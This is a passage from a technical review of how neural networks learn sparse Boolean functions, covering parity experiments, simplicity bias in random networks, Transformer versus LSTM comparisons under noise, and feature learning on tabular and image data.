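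The networks started with either standard or sparse weights. In the standard setup, every hidden unit begins with small random weights on all the inputs. In the sparse setup, each begins with non-zero weights on just two randomly chosen inputs, although training can change all its weights. The table gives the share of 50 runs that succeeded when three of the 100 input bits were relevant.

| Hidden units | 2,000 examples, standard | 2,000 examples, sparse | 3,000 examples, standard | 3,000 examples, sparse |
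|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| 300 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

More data can make up for less width. With 6,000 examples, 98% of the runs with 100 hidden units and standard starting weights succeeded. Extra width never clearly hurt the results, even though it worsens the usual bounds on sample size. Those bounds have to cover every function the network could represent, and a wider network can represent more, but training reaches only some of those functions.

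About 24 random examples are enough to single out a three-bit parity among 100 bits. The networks needed about 3,000, roughly a hundred times that minimum, whereas a kernel method would need about 81,000 to halve its squared error. The networks' success with 3,000 examples therefore shows that they adapted their features to the relevant bits.

Longer training could partly make up for a lack of data. With 3,000 examples and batches of 32, a full run passes over the dataset more than 1,000 times. When the dataset was barely large enough, training took longer, and some networks fitted all the training examples long before their test error fell, a pattern known as grokking. In similar runs by Barak and colleagues, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, let networks generalise from smaller datasets, but too much of it stopped them from learning at all.

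More data sometimes lowered the success rate. When networks with 10,000 hidden units had to learn a function of three relevant bits among 200, every run succeeded with 20,000 examples, 2% did with 100,000, and 92% did with a million. Edelman and colleagues had chosen the learning rate, batch size and weight decay to suit this width and problem. They don't explain the dip, but they found that its location depends on the amount of weight decay and that it disappeared with 100,000 hidden units. A failed run in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the dataset was too small.

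### A wide network as a parallel search

Edelman and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to lucky initialization. Each hidden unit starts with different weights, and some starting weights make the relevant bits much easier to detect. A wider network is more likely to contain a few units with such weights, and training then amplifies those units.

If four of 100 bits are relevant and each unit starts with equal weights on 25 randomly chosen bits, about one unit in 310 includes all four relevant bits. Detecting them with such a unit takes on the order of 25³ examples instead of 100³, which is 64 times fewer. Edelman and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off between width and data for gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Their result is consistent with the query bound, which limits width, training time, data and chance of success only jointly.

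The same reasoning explains part of the table. If each unit starts with two non-zero weights and three of the 100 bits are relevant, both weights fall on relevant bits in one unit out of 1,650. The chance that a network contains at least one such unit is 17% for 300 units, 45% for 1,000 and 84% for 3,000. With 3,000 examples, the measured success rates were 16%, 42% and 100%. The match is much worse with 2,000 examples, where success jumped from 6% with 1,000 units to 100% with 3,000, so having at least one such unit can't be the whole explanation.

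Edelman and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a network of 100 units to compute the parity of five bits out of 50. They kept the five units with the largest final weights and reset them to their starting values. When retrained on new random examples, this small network learned quickly, while most networks of five newly initialized units did not. The five units' success therefore depended more on their starting values than on which examples they saw.

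This seems to contradict Barak and colleagues, who found that extra width brought no parallel speed-up. The results probably differ because of the data. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, ordinary units also find the relevant bits eventually, and no units find them early enough for extra width to speed up learning. With a fixed dataset, most units may never separate the signal from chance correlations in the sample, so the network's success can depend on having a few exceptional units that do.

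Sparse starting weights also treat the coordinate axes as special, so Ng's lower bound for learners that ignore the choice of axes doesn't apply. This helps when the target depends on a few coordinates, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit when the target depends on a few arbitrary directions.

### What untrained networks prefer

Other experiments test which functions a network computes before any training. The experimenter draws the weights at random, records the network's output on every possible input, and repeats this many times. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that networks of max(t, 0) units produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.

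Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks with seven input bits, ten layers and 40 units per layer. They drew 100 million sets of weights for each setting and found that the probabilities of different functions varied over many orders of magnitude. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be below one in 10^22.

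To measure complexity, they wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 bits and used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when the string keeps repeating earlier patterns. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

How fast a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each bit, all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls by a factor of only 2^0.8 per bit, each level is 2^0.2 times as likely as the one below it, and a level 100 bits higher is about a million times as likely.

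Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the preference by using tanh activations and changing the size of the starting weights. When these weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally common. Complex functions dominated at a standard deviation of 8, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the rest. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

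Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the preference. But Mingard and colleagues could roughly predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions using only the random networks and the training data. For this small problem, SGD therefore seems to select among the functions that fit the training data much as random sampling would.

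### Simple functions and functions of few coordinates

A preference for simple functions is different from a preference for few relevant coordinates. The function that is +1 only when all n bits are +1 has a very short description, but it depends on every bit. It is also an extreme example of a function that gives the same output on nearly all inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that very wide random networks increasingly favour such functions as the number of max(t, 0) layers grows.

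In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use another measure of simplicity. They study networks with two layers of discrete weights, which correspond exactly to formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "and" clauses), and count the entries in all the clauses. The majority of three bits needs three clauses of two bits each, or six entries. The parity of three bits needs four clauses of three, or 12 entries, so it is less simple by this count than an "and" of ten bits, which needs only ten. The correspondence lets them follow in detail how such a network learns, but they train it with a Monte Carlo method, so the results don't automatically carry over to SGD.

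Experiments with seven bits also make sparse functions look more common than they are on longer inputs. For example, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of seven bits, with random Gaussian weights, has roughly a one in seven chance of agreeing with some single bit, or its opposite, on at least 90% of inputs. With 100 bits, the chance is around 10^-20, because one weight would have to be far larger than the combined effect of the other 99.

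Barak and colleagues similarly point out that, with standard starting weights, the probability that a whole untrained network correlates noticeably with any given sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. Their networks learned sparse parities anyway, so the preference for those few bits must come from training. The preference before training better explains why networks avoid needlessly complex functions when many functions fit the data.

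Even that preference depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measures the complexity of random networks by the frequencies in their Fourier decomposition, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well their outputs compress. It attributes the preference for simplicity to common components such as max(t, 0) units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation. Networks of max(t, 0) units kept the preference at every depth and weight size. With other activations, it could weaken as the weights grew, and networks built directly from Fourier components did not have it.

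This agrees with the experiments on tanh and rules out the broader claim that neural networks prefer simple functions regardless of the networks' components. *Neural Redshift* also reports that weakening the preference can help with complex targets such as modular arithmetic. Matching the network's typical complexity to the target's improves generalisation but doesn't guarantee it, because two equally complex functions can have nothing else in common.

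### Predicting the order and speed of learning

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, try to predict the whole training curve from a few numbers. They replace the network with a simpler model that multiplies the input by a trainable matrix, forms all possible products of the resulting numbers, and takes a trainable weighted sum of those products. For a target with few terms, training this model reduces to a small set of differential equations, with one variable for each relevant coordinate and one for each term.

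Take the target z₁z₂, where each z is a Gaussian coordinate rescaled to have variance 1. The equations track the hidden weights a₁ and a₂ and the output weight b. Early in training, while the error is still large, they grow at the rates

b′ = c·a₁a₂,  a₁′ = c·b·a₂,  a₂′ = c·b·a₁

where c is proportional to the product of the original coordinates' standard deviations. If a₁ and a₂ both start at a₀ and b starts at zero, then a₁² and a₂² both remain equal to b² + a₀². So b′ = c·(b² + a₀²), and b begins to grow explosively as the time approaches π/(2c·a₀).

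For the squared term z₁² − 1, the same weight appears twice, which doubles its gradient. This gives a₁² = 2b² + a₀² and shortens the learning time by a factor of √2. The model therefore predicts that a network learns a squared term in about 29% fewer steps than a product of two different coordinates, other things being equal. Turnbull and colleagues found this difference in real networks with one hidden layer.

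Differences in scale between coordinates also affect the order of learning. Halving a coordinate's standard deviation roughly doubles the time needed to learn it, and halving the standard deviations of both coordinates in a product quadruples the time needed to learn the product. The coordinates in Turnbull and colleagues' experiments had very different variances, and the formula predicted the learning times of many targets well.

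The predictions are less precise for staircase functions. For z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the equations give a loss curve with three steps. The networks' curves roughly followed it, dropping at about the predicted times. Turnbull and colleagues have no simple formula for these times, so they solve the equations numerically. They emphasise that they didn't derive the equations from the network, and they call the agreement surprising.

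The equations can't predict how long it takes to find the relevant coordinates in noisy data, because they use exact average gradients. These gradients are zero for every irrelevant coordinate, so the input length n affects the predicted time only through the size of the starting weights. If a₀ is 1/√n and the variances stay fixed, the predicted time for a product of k coordinates grows like n^((k−1)/2), whereas online SGD needs about n^(k−1) steps.

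The model also treats the hidden layer as a whole, while the units in a real network specialise in different parts of the target. For z₁ + z₁z₂, the units clearly specialised, but the predicted loss curve was still close to the actual one. For other targets, specialisation mattered more and the predictions were less accurate.

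## Controlled experiments on Transformers and recurrent networks

The logarithmic sample bound for attention layers applies only once training has found small weights that fit the data. Edelman and colleagues therefore tested whether the number of examples needed in ordinary training also grows with the logarithm of the input length. They trained Transformers to compute the AND of three unknown bits, which is 1 only when all three are 1, on inputs of 100 to 1,100 bits. They measured the training set size needed to generalise, using 40 trials and five random restarts. A logarithmic curve fitted the results.

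Over this range, the input length n grows elevenfold, while its logarithm grows by only 52%. A sample size proportional to n would have been easy to distinguish from logarithmic growth, but one proportional to a small power such as n^0.17 would not, because that power also grows by about half. In the seminar slides *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, Edelman calls the result consistent with logarithmic growth.

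An AND is also easy to find. The experiment used biased input bits. If each bit is 1 about 79% of the time, the AND is 1 half the time, and each relevant bit has a correlation of 0.51 with the label. Gradient descent can then find each relevant bit separately, so the experiment is much better evidence about the number of examples needed than about the computation needed to search. Edelman and colleagues also trained a one-layer Transformer on the parity of three bits among 15, with fresh examples at every step. It learned the function, but there are only 455 possible triples to search.

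### What untrained networks compute

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared Transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads the input one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step, trainable functions called gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new item to add. After the last item, the network computes its answer from the memory. A Transformer can use any input position directly, whereas an LSTM has to keep an early bit in memory through all the later steps.

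They first drew weights at random and estimated the average sensitivity of the resulting functions, divided by the number of input bits, n. On 20-bit inputs, with weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most Transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher values, though still below 1/2, the value for a typical random function. Adding layers raised the Transformers' sensitivity, but even with 12 layers it stayed well below that of one-layer recurrent networks. The Transformers' sensitivity fell as inputs grew longer, while the LSTMs' sensitivity remained high even at 200 bits.

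Among 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits. None of 10 million random Transformers did, which fits Hahn and Rofin's theorem. For comparison, a function drawn at random from all functions of five bits has less than a one in two billion chance of being parity or its opposite.

Few people would start training from weights this large. Xavier initialization, a common method, draws weights with a standard deviation of 1/√d for a layer of d units, which is about 0.06 when d = 256. With these weights, both Transformers and recurrent networks computed functions of low sensitivity, and the Transformers' sensitivity was only somewhat lower. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that random Transformers have low sensitivity because their attention falls almost entirely on single positions, which limits the functions they can compute. Large weights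 produce this kind of attention, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary starting weights.

### Training on random labels

A second experiment started from ordinary weights and measured how sensitivity changed during training. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, gave each a random label, and trained Transformers and LSTMs until they fitted every label. They repeated this for 20 datasets, with 100 runs of each kind of network. Sensitivity rose in both, but it ended much lower in the Transformers.

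There is no true function here for a network to learn, and the data hardly constrain the network's sensitivity. The chance that 1,000 random 40-bit strings contain a pair that differs in a single bit is about one in 55,000. The difference therefore comes from the networks and their training. This experiment is better evidence of a practical difference in inductive bias than the one with large random weights, because these networks started from weights that people use in practice.

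### Sparse functions with wrong labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues then studied targets that depend on only a few input bits. The table gives the results for their main tasks, with accuracy measured on new, correctly labelled inputs.

| Target | Input bits | Wrong training labels | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 100 to 700 | up to 30% | near-perfect | below 75% on longer inputs |
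| Majority of 5 bits | 50 to 200 | up to 30% | near-perfect | below 75% on longer inputs |
| Ten random functions of 5 bits | 50 | 10% | perfect on all ten | poor |
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | none, or 5% to 20% | perfect | about 50% |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | none | failed | learned easily |

The LSTMs fitted all 30,000 training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new inputs. A shortage of examples does not explain this failure, because there are only 91,390 possible parities of four bits among 40, and about 24 correctly labelled examples are enough to single out the right one.

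A natural explanation for the reversal in the last row is that an LSTM needs less memory to compute the parity of every bit than the parity of four particular bits. For every bit, it needs to store only whether it has seen an even or odd number of −1s, and it can apply the same rule at every step. For four particular bits, it must also track its position, which raises the number of memory states from two to about 80. A Transformer can attend to the four positions but has trouble with a function that depends on all 40. Position can't be the whole explanation for the LSTMs, though, because they still failed when Bhattamishra and colleagues gave them trainable position vectors.

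With 10% of the labels wrong, the Transformers' training accuracy levelled off at 90%. They had learned the parity but had not fitted the wrong labels, of which there were about 3,000. In some runs they began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones.

A preference for low average sensitivity doesn't by itself explain why Transformers ignore wrong labels. There are about a trillion 40-bit inputs, so a function could match all 3,000 wrong labels, agree with the true parity everywhere else, and have almost the same average sensitivity as the true parity. For the preference to explain this, it would also have to be hard for Transformers to make exceptions for isolated inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias may be related to the Transformers' success on sparse parities but does not directly explain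 it, and that they don't know why LSTMs overfit.

The contrast also appears only within a certain range of sizes. On 20-bit inputs, LSTMs as well as Transformers learned the parity of four bits. On 50-bit inputs, Transformers learned every function of three bits with 10% label noise, but Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to generalise well with five relevant bits among 100. The results also depend on the amount of training data. For the parity of four bits among 40, Transformers sometimes succeeded in fewer than 10,000 steps with 2,500 examples, but every run overfitted with 1,000.

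The failure with five bits among 100 presumably concerns parities and similarly hard functions, because Transformers easily learned the majority of five bits among 200. Most random functions of five bits are also much easier to learn than a parity. A random function assigns an output to each of the 32 settings of its bits, and any given relevant bit has zero correlation with the output in only 14% of these functions. The ten random functions in the table therefore probably required little searching for the relevant bits.

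In these experiments, all the inputs for a given task had the same length, which limits how far the findings generalise. When Bhattamishra and colleagues varied the input length within similar sparse tasks, Transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well.

### Wrong inputs instead of wrong labels

Errors in the inputs have a different effect from errors in the labels. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, regardless of the input, the most common label for each input is still correct. A learner that predicts the training labels as well as possible therefore learns the true function.

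Now suppose the label comes from the true input x, but the learner sees a copy z in which each bit has flipped with probability p. Many different true inputs could produce the same z, so the best prediction is the label most likely given z, which may differ from the true function's value at z.

A preference for low sensitivity is clearly useful if the noise appears only after training. Flipping each bit with probability p changes a function's output with probability at most p times its average sensitivity. At p = 0.05, this bound is 7.5% for the majority of three bits and 20% for the parity of four. The harder case is a network that has to learn from noisy inputs.

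Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by Simplicity*, 2026) asked whether networks trained on noisy inputs still learn the true function. They used 2,000 training examples to teach networks the majority of five bits among 20 or 40, or of three among 50. For each noise level, they trained 300 Transformers and 300 LSTMs with random starting weights and settings. Without noise, both kinds of network reliably learned the majorities. At modest noise levels, the median Transformer did better than the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy that the noise allows.

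They also tested the parity of four bits among 20, with 5,000 examples. Many runs failed even on clean data. When trained on noisy inputs, some Transformers still reached 95% accuracy on clean ones, but almost no LSTMs did.

Parities are a special case, because noise in their inputs is equivalent to noise in their labels. Write each observed bit as zᵢ = xᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is −1 if the bit flipped and +1 otherwise. Then

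x₁x₂x₃x₄ = z₁z₂z₃z₄ · e₁e₂e₃e₄

The flips are independent of the observed bits when the inputs are fair coin flips. The label is therefore the parity of the observed bits, with a random error whenever an odd number of the four have flipped. For k relevant bits, this happens with probability

(1 − (1 − 2p)^k) / 2

With p = 0.1, the effective label noise for parity is 29.5% with four relevant bits and 44.6% with ten. This makes training harder, but the true parity is still the best predictor. The majority of an odd number of bits is also its own best predictor, although the chance of an error then depends on the observed input. Weinberger and Shayevitz call such functions self-predicting, and Peters and colleagues point out that most functions aren't.

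### How noisy inputs favour simpler functions

To find the best predictor, average the true function f over all the inputs that could lie behind z, weighted by their probabilities. This average is written T_(1−2p) f(z), and the best prediction is its sign:

sign(T_(1−2p) f(z))

The average is easy to compute from the Fourier expansion, because noise multiplies the weight on a parity of s bits by (1 − 2p)^s. At p = 0.25, single bits keep half their weight, pairs a quarter and triples an eighth. Noise therefore removes most of the weight on large parities, which contribute most to a function's sensitivity.

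Take the function that is +1 only if all three relevant bits are +1. It has a constant term of −3/4 and a weight of 1/4 on each of the seven parities of those bits. When all three observed bits are +1, the average at p = 0.25 is

−3/4 + (3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 + 1/8)/4 = −0.16

The best prediction is −1 for every input, because even when all three observed bits are +1, the chance that all three true bits are +1 is only 0.75³, or 42%.

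| Predictor | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on noisy inputs | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 3/4 | 85.5% | 100% |
| Always −1 | 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

For this function, when p exceeds about 21%, a constant function is the best predictor on the noisy data. A learner that does as well as possible on that data therefore never learns which bits matter, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Below that threshold, the true function remains the best predictor.

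Peters and colleagues proved that, for random functions of many bits, the best predictor is on average less sensitive than the true function. By their formula, the best predictor's average sensitivity is about 0.43n at p = 0.1, 0.34n at p = 0.2 and 0.24n at p = 0.3, compared with about 0.5n for the true function.

Peters and colleagues give an exception, a threshold function of six bits for which, at a high noise level, the best predictor is more sensitive than the function itself. But they found no exceptions among functions of up to four bits, or among several million random functions of five to eight bits. The result also depends on the flips being independent, since correlated errors can preserve parities of many bits better than parities of few.

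### Failure on random functions

They then trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions with mostly five to seven relevant bits among ten, flipping up to 30% of the input bits. Each network had 5,000 training examples. The Transformers predicted new noisy data almost as well as possible and overfitted very little. On clean inputs, they were accurate only when the true function was close to the best predictor for noisy data, and their accuracy fell as the difference in sensitivity between the two functions grew.

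A learner with no preference for simple functions could fail in the same way. Training rewards accuracy on noisy data, and whenever the best predictor differs from the true function, it is at least as accurate on that data. Given enough examples, the learner would therefore move towards the best predictor. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is hard to separate from a preference for simple functions in this experiment.

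It also provides little evidence about finding a few relevant bits in a long input, because its inputs have only ten bits and at least half of them are relevant. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so the training set contains each observed input about five times on average. At flip rates below about 10%, the best predictor was usually the true function. The problem therefore requires substantial noise and an unfavourable function.

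### The trap

To isolate the preference for simplicity, Peters and colleagues looked for a function whose best predictor is less sensitive than the function itself but hardly more accurate. They chose one that depends on eight of 14 bits and is +1 when exactly three or four of the eight are +1. With p = 0.2, its best predictor can be computed from the number of observed +1s.

| Observed +1s among the eight bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
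|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is +1 | 34% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 42% |
| True function | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Best predictor | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The best predictor and the true function differ only when exactly two of the eight bits are +1, which happens for 11% of inputs. The best predictor is right on 62.4% of noisy examples, and the true function is right on 62.0%. Their average sensitivities are about 2.6 and 3.5, respectively.

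Of 10,000 training examples, about 1,094 have exactly two +1s among the relevant bits. On average, 566 of these have the label +1, which is only 19 more than half, and chance alone typically moves this number by about 17. The training data therefore give little evidence for either function over the other, so the network's inductive bias can strongly influence which one it learns.

The Transformers moved towards the simpler function instead of the true one. The LSTMs memorised the training examples, so they learned neither function.

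Peters and colleagues then subtracted λ times an estimate of the network's average sensitivity from the loss, so that training rewarded higher sensitivity. (They write in the abstract that the extra term penalises highly sensitive solutions, but their formula penalises solutions of low sensitivity.) With λ = 1, Transformers now learned the true function. This is the best evidence in the paper that the preference for simplicity matters, because the networks, the task and the noise stayed the same.

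The method worked only for a narrow range of λ, and the right value is hard to choose. Practitioners usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data. If those data are also noisy, the simpler function scores slightly higher on them, so practitioners would tend to pick a value that leaves the network stuck on that function. With clean data they could choose better, but they could also train the network on those data.

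The method fails when the difference in accuracy is bigger. Peters and colleagues also tested the majority of four bits among 30, counting a tie as +1, with 32% of the input bits flipped. The best predictor outputs +1 unless all four observed bits are −1. It is right on 70.2% of noisy examples, compared with 68.0% for the true majority, but it gets a quarter of clean inputs wrong. Transformers typically failed to learn the true function for many values of λ. The median Transformer also lost almost all of its earlier advantage over the best LSTM, so its success on the majorities of three and five bits depended on those functions being self-predicting.

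### Parities over half the input

Paren compared Transformers with feedforward networks instead of LSTMs, using parities of half the bits in a block, so k is about n/2 for a task with a single block of n bits. Some datasets had several blocks, each with its own parity that agreed with the label at a chosen rate. The errors are in the output of the parity, so they amount to label noise in a task with one block, although Paren calls these parities noisy features.

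The Transformers were less affected by noise than the feedforward networks and overfitted less. However, they had more difficulty learning large parities, even when those parities predicted the label well and training data were plentiful. The feedforward networks improved steadily on large parities as the dataset grew.

More data sometimes made the Transformers worse. In one comparison, test accuracy fell when Paren doubled the network's width and the number of training steps and increased the training set from 8,000 to 240,000 examples. With batches of 256, the network trained on each example about 320 times in the smaller set but only about 21 times in the larger one.

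The drop occurred because the Transformers hadn't finished learning. They weren't overfitting, since accuracy on the larger training sets was also low. Paren then made the number of steps proportional to the number of examples, so that each example again appeared about 320 times. This weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The Transformers could now learn larger parities from larger datasets, but when they had only partly learned a parity, training on more distinct examples was still slower.

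Paren connects this result to Charton and Kempe's 2024 finding that Transformers can learn some algorithmic tasks faster from a small set of repeated examples than from a large set used once. Repetition also helped in Wen and colleagues' runs on six bits among 20. The theorems on reused batches don't explain this benefit, because the advantage they describe disappears when the label takes only two values.

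The comparison between the two kinds of network has several confounds:

- At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feedforward network.
- The Transformer trained with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and gradient clipping. The feedforward network used neither weight decay nor dropout.
- The Transformer's learning rate was a third of the feedforward network's.

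Weight decay and dropout discourage a network from memorising individual examples, so they could partly explain the Transformers' resistance to noise. A lower learning rate could partly explain their slowness. Paren chose the sizes so that both kinds of network would succeed on some parities and fail on others, and argues that no single way of matching them is clearly fair. This design is reasonable for studying how each network responds to more data or more noise, but it provides much weaker evidence that attention itself causes the differences.

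These targets are also not sparse. There are 184,756 candidate sets for 20 bits and about 138 billion for 40, compared with 91,390 for parities of four bits among 40. Their average sensitivity is n/2, the same as for a typical random function. A learner biased toward low sensitivity should do badly on such targets, so Paren's results are compatible with those on sparse functions.

### When the preference helps, and at what sizes

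Together, the experiments suggest that Transformers benefit from their preference for low sensitivity under two conditions. The true function must predict the training data at least as well as any simpler function, and the relevant bits must be few enough, or easy enough to detect, for training to find them. The first condition still holds when the labels are noisy, but it often fails when the inputs are very noisy. The parity of all 40 bits meets the first condition, since no simpler function predicts clean labels, but Transformers still failed to learn it.

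The preference seems to matter most when a network could fit the training set in many ways and the data don't settle which is right. LSTMs trained on 30,000 examples of a sparse parity fit them in a way that was useless on new inputs, while Transformers learned the parity. But the two designs also differ in how directly they access each position in the input. In the trap experiment, Peters and colleagues changed a network's preference while keeping its design fixed. None of the sparse parity experiments did this, so we can't say how much of the Transformers' advantage on those tasks comes from the preference.

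The input sizes are modest. The clearest contrast on parities is at 40 bits. LSTMs still succeeded at 20 bits, and Transformers struggled at 100 bits when five were relevant. On easier functions, the successes extend up to 200 bits for the majority of five, 700 for a single bit and 1,100 for the AND of three. There are about 75 million ways to choose five relevant bits from 100, and a computer checking a billion per second could try them all in less than a tenth of a second.

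## Evidence from tables, text and images

A network may do well on natural data because of the data, the architecture or the training method, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Tables are closest to the theory because each column means the same thing in every row, so it makes sense to ask which columns matter.

### Tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared neural networks with decision-tree methods on 45 datasets. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, and these methods combine many trees. With at most 10,000 training rows, the tree methods performed better no matter how long the search for good settings lasted.

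To find out why, they altered the tables. They ranked the columns by importance using a random forest, which is a tree method, so a column that only a network could use would have ranked low. Removing the bottom half hardly changed the accuracy of a tree method, and the same method did poorly when trained only on the removed columns. Many columns therefore carried little information about the answer, as in the theory of sparse functions. Removing the low-ranked columns narrowed the gap between trees and ordinary feedforward networks, and adding columns of pure noise widened it.

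They also rotated the data, replacing each column with a random mixture of all the columns. Rotation preserves all the information in a table, but an answer that depended on three columns now depends on nearly every one. After rotation, the ranking reversed and networks did better than trees. One feedforward design was unaffected, as Ng's argument about rotations predicts. So the trees' lead must have depended on the original columns, not just on how much information the tables contained.

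Irrelevant columns explained only part of the trees' advantage. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels, so that nearby rows had similar answers, the trees became less accurate, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. The trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks missed.

After their parity experiments on fixed datasets, Edelman and colleagues tried the same remedies on 16 of these classification tasks. They used very wide networks and started each hidden unit with non-zero weights on only two columns. Extra width nearly always helped, and the sparse starting weights sometimes did, mostly when training data were scarce. The table counts the tasks on which the best networks and the best random forests each had the lower median error.

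| Share of training data | Network better | Forest better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Many of the differences are below one percentage point. Still, the forests' lead was clearest with the least data, when a good guess about the relevant columns should help most. Edelman and colleagues suggest that wide networks search for relevant columns in parallel, as they do for parities, but they infer this from accuracy. The search would also be much easier in these tables than for parities, because all but one have at most 55 columns, which allow only 26,235 triples.

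A network can also acquire a preference for few columns from its training data. *TabPFN* (2022) presents a Transformer that trains on synthetic tables and then classifies the rows of a new table without further training. Adding noise columns hurt its accuracy, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a tree method, stayed fairly constant. The paper suggests adding more uninformative columns to the synthetic tables, without changing the architecture.

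By 2025, the ranking from 2022 was out of date. That year, Hollmann and colleagues published a successor, TabPFN-v2, in *Nature*, and it beat tuned tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *xRFM* (2025) uses a tree to divide the rows into groups, then applies a kernel method that learns which columns matter within each group. This suits tables where different columns matter for, say, high and low incomes. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) counts methods of this family among the state of the art for tables. Neural networks can therefore match trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, but these rankings don't show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring irrelevant columns.

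### Measuring which inputs a network uses

The kernel method in *xRFM* relies on the average gradient outer product. For a trained function f, this is a matrix G with one row and one column for each input coordinate. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the average, over the training inputs, of the slope of f in xᵢ times its slope in xⱼ. The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is therefore the average squared slope in xᵢ, which is zero if f does not depend on that coordinate.

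The formula for the majority of three bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, has slope (1 − x₂x₃)/2 in x₁. This slope is 1 when x₂ and x₃ differ and 0 when they agree, so G₁₁ is 1/2, the influence of x₁. The three diagonal entries add up to 3/2, the average sensitivity. A trained network may match the formula only at ±1 inputs, so its slopes can differ from the formula's.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; published in *Science* in 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed that G describes what a network's weights learn. Their neural feature ansatz is that WᵀW is proportional to G, where W is a layer's weight matrix and G is computed with respect to that layer's inputs. Across 121 tables, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on four face-recognition tasks,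 the correlation was at least 0.97.

Later work showed that this rule does not always hold. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in linear networks with L layers, trained from balanced starting weights, WᵀW is proportional to G raised to the power 1/L. They also found non-linear networks that break the rule while fitting their training data as closely as desired.

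*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts instead from weight decay. When training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the pull of the decay on W exactly balances the gradient of the loss. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW = −(1/m) · Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input on example i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. This equation holds exactly at convergence, but its right-hand side is not G. A high correlation with G therefore doesn't establish that the network learns by computing anything like G.

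G works well for building a learner, though. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fit a kernel method, compute G from the result, and use G to redefine the distance between inputs, so that coordinates with small slopes count for less. They then refit the kernel method and repeat the process. For linear models, the slopes are the weights, so each round favours the coordinates whose weights are already large. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) connects this procedure with classical algorithms for finding sparse solutions.

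On the 121 tables, the method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without the repeated reweighting. The two differ only in feature learning, so feature learning accounts for the 1.6 percentage points. The ordinary neural networks in the comparison also learn features but reached only 79.4%, so other differences between the methods mattered more than feature learning. The tables have about 29 columns on average, which limits how much ignoring irrelevant columns can help.

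### Faces and objects

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to recognise features such as glasses or a smile in photographs with 27,648 input values each. They then kept only the 553 values (2%) that the first layer weighted most heavily, blanked out the rest and trained new networks, which were consistently more accurate. These tasks therefore come close to depending on a small, fixed set of inputs, although that set is still far larger than in any of the parity experiments.

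This works because the photographs are close-ups of faces, so glasses appear in roughly the same place each time. In most photographs, the object could be anywhere, so no fixed 2% of the pixels would be enough.

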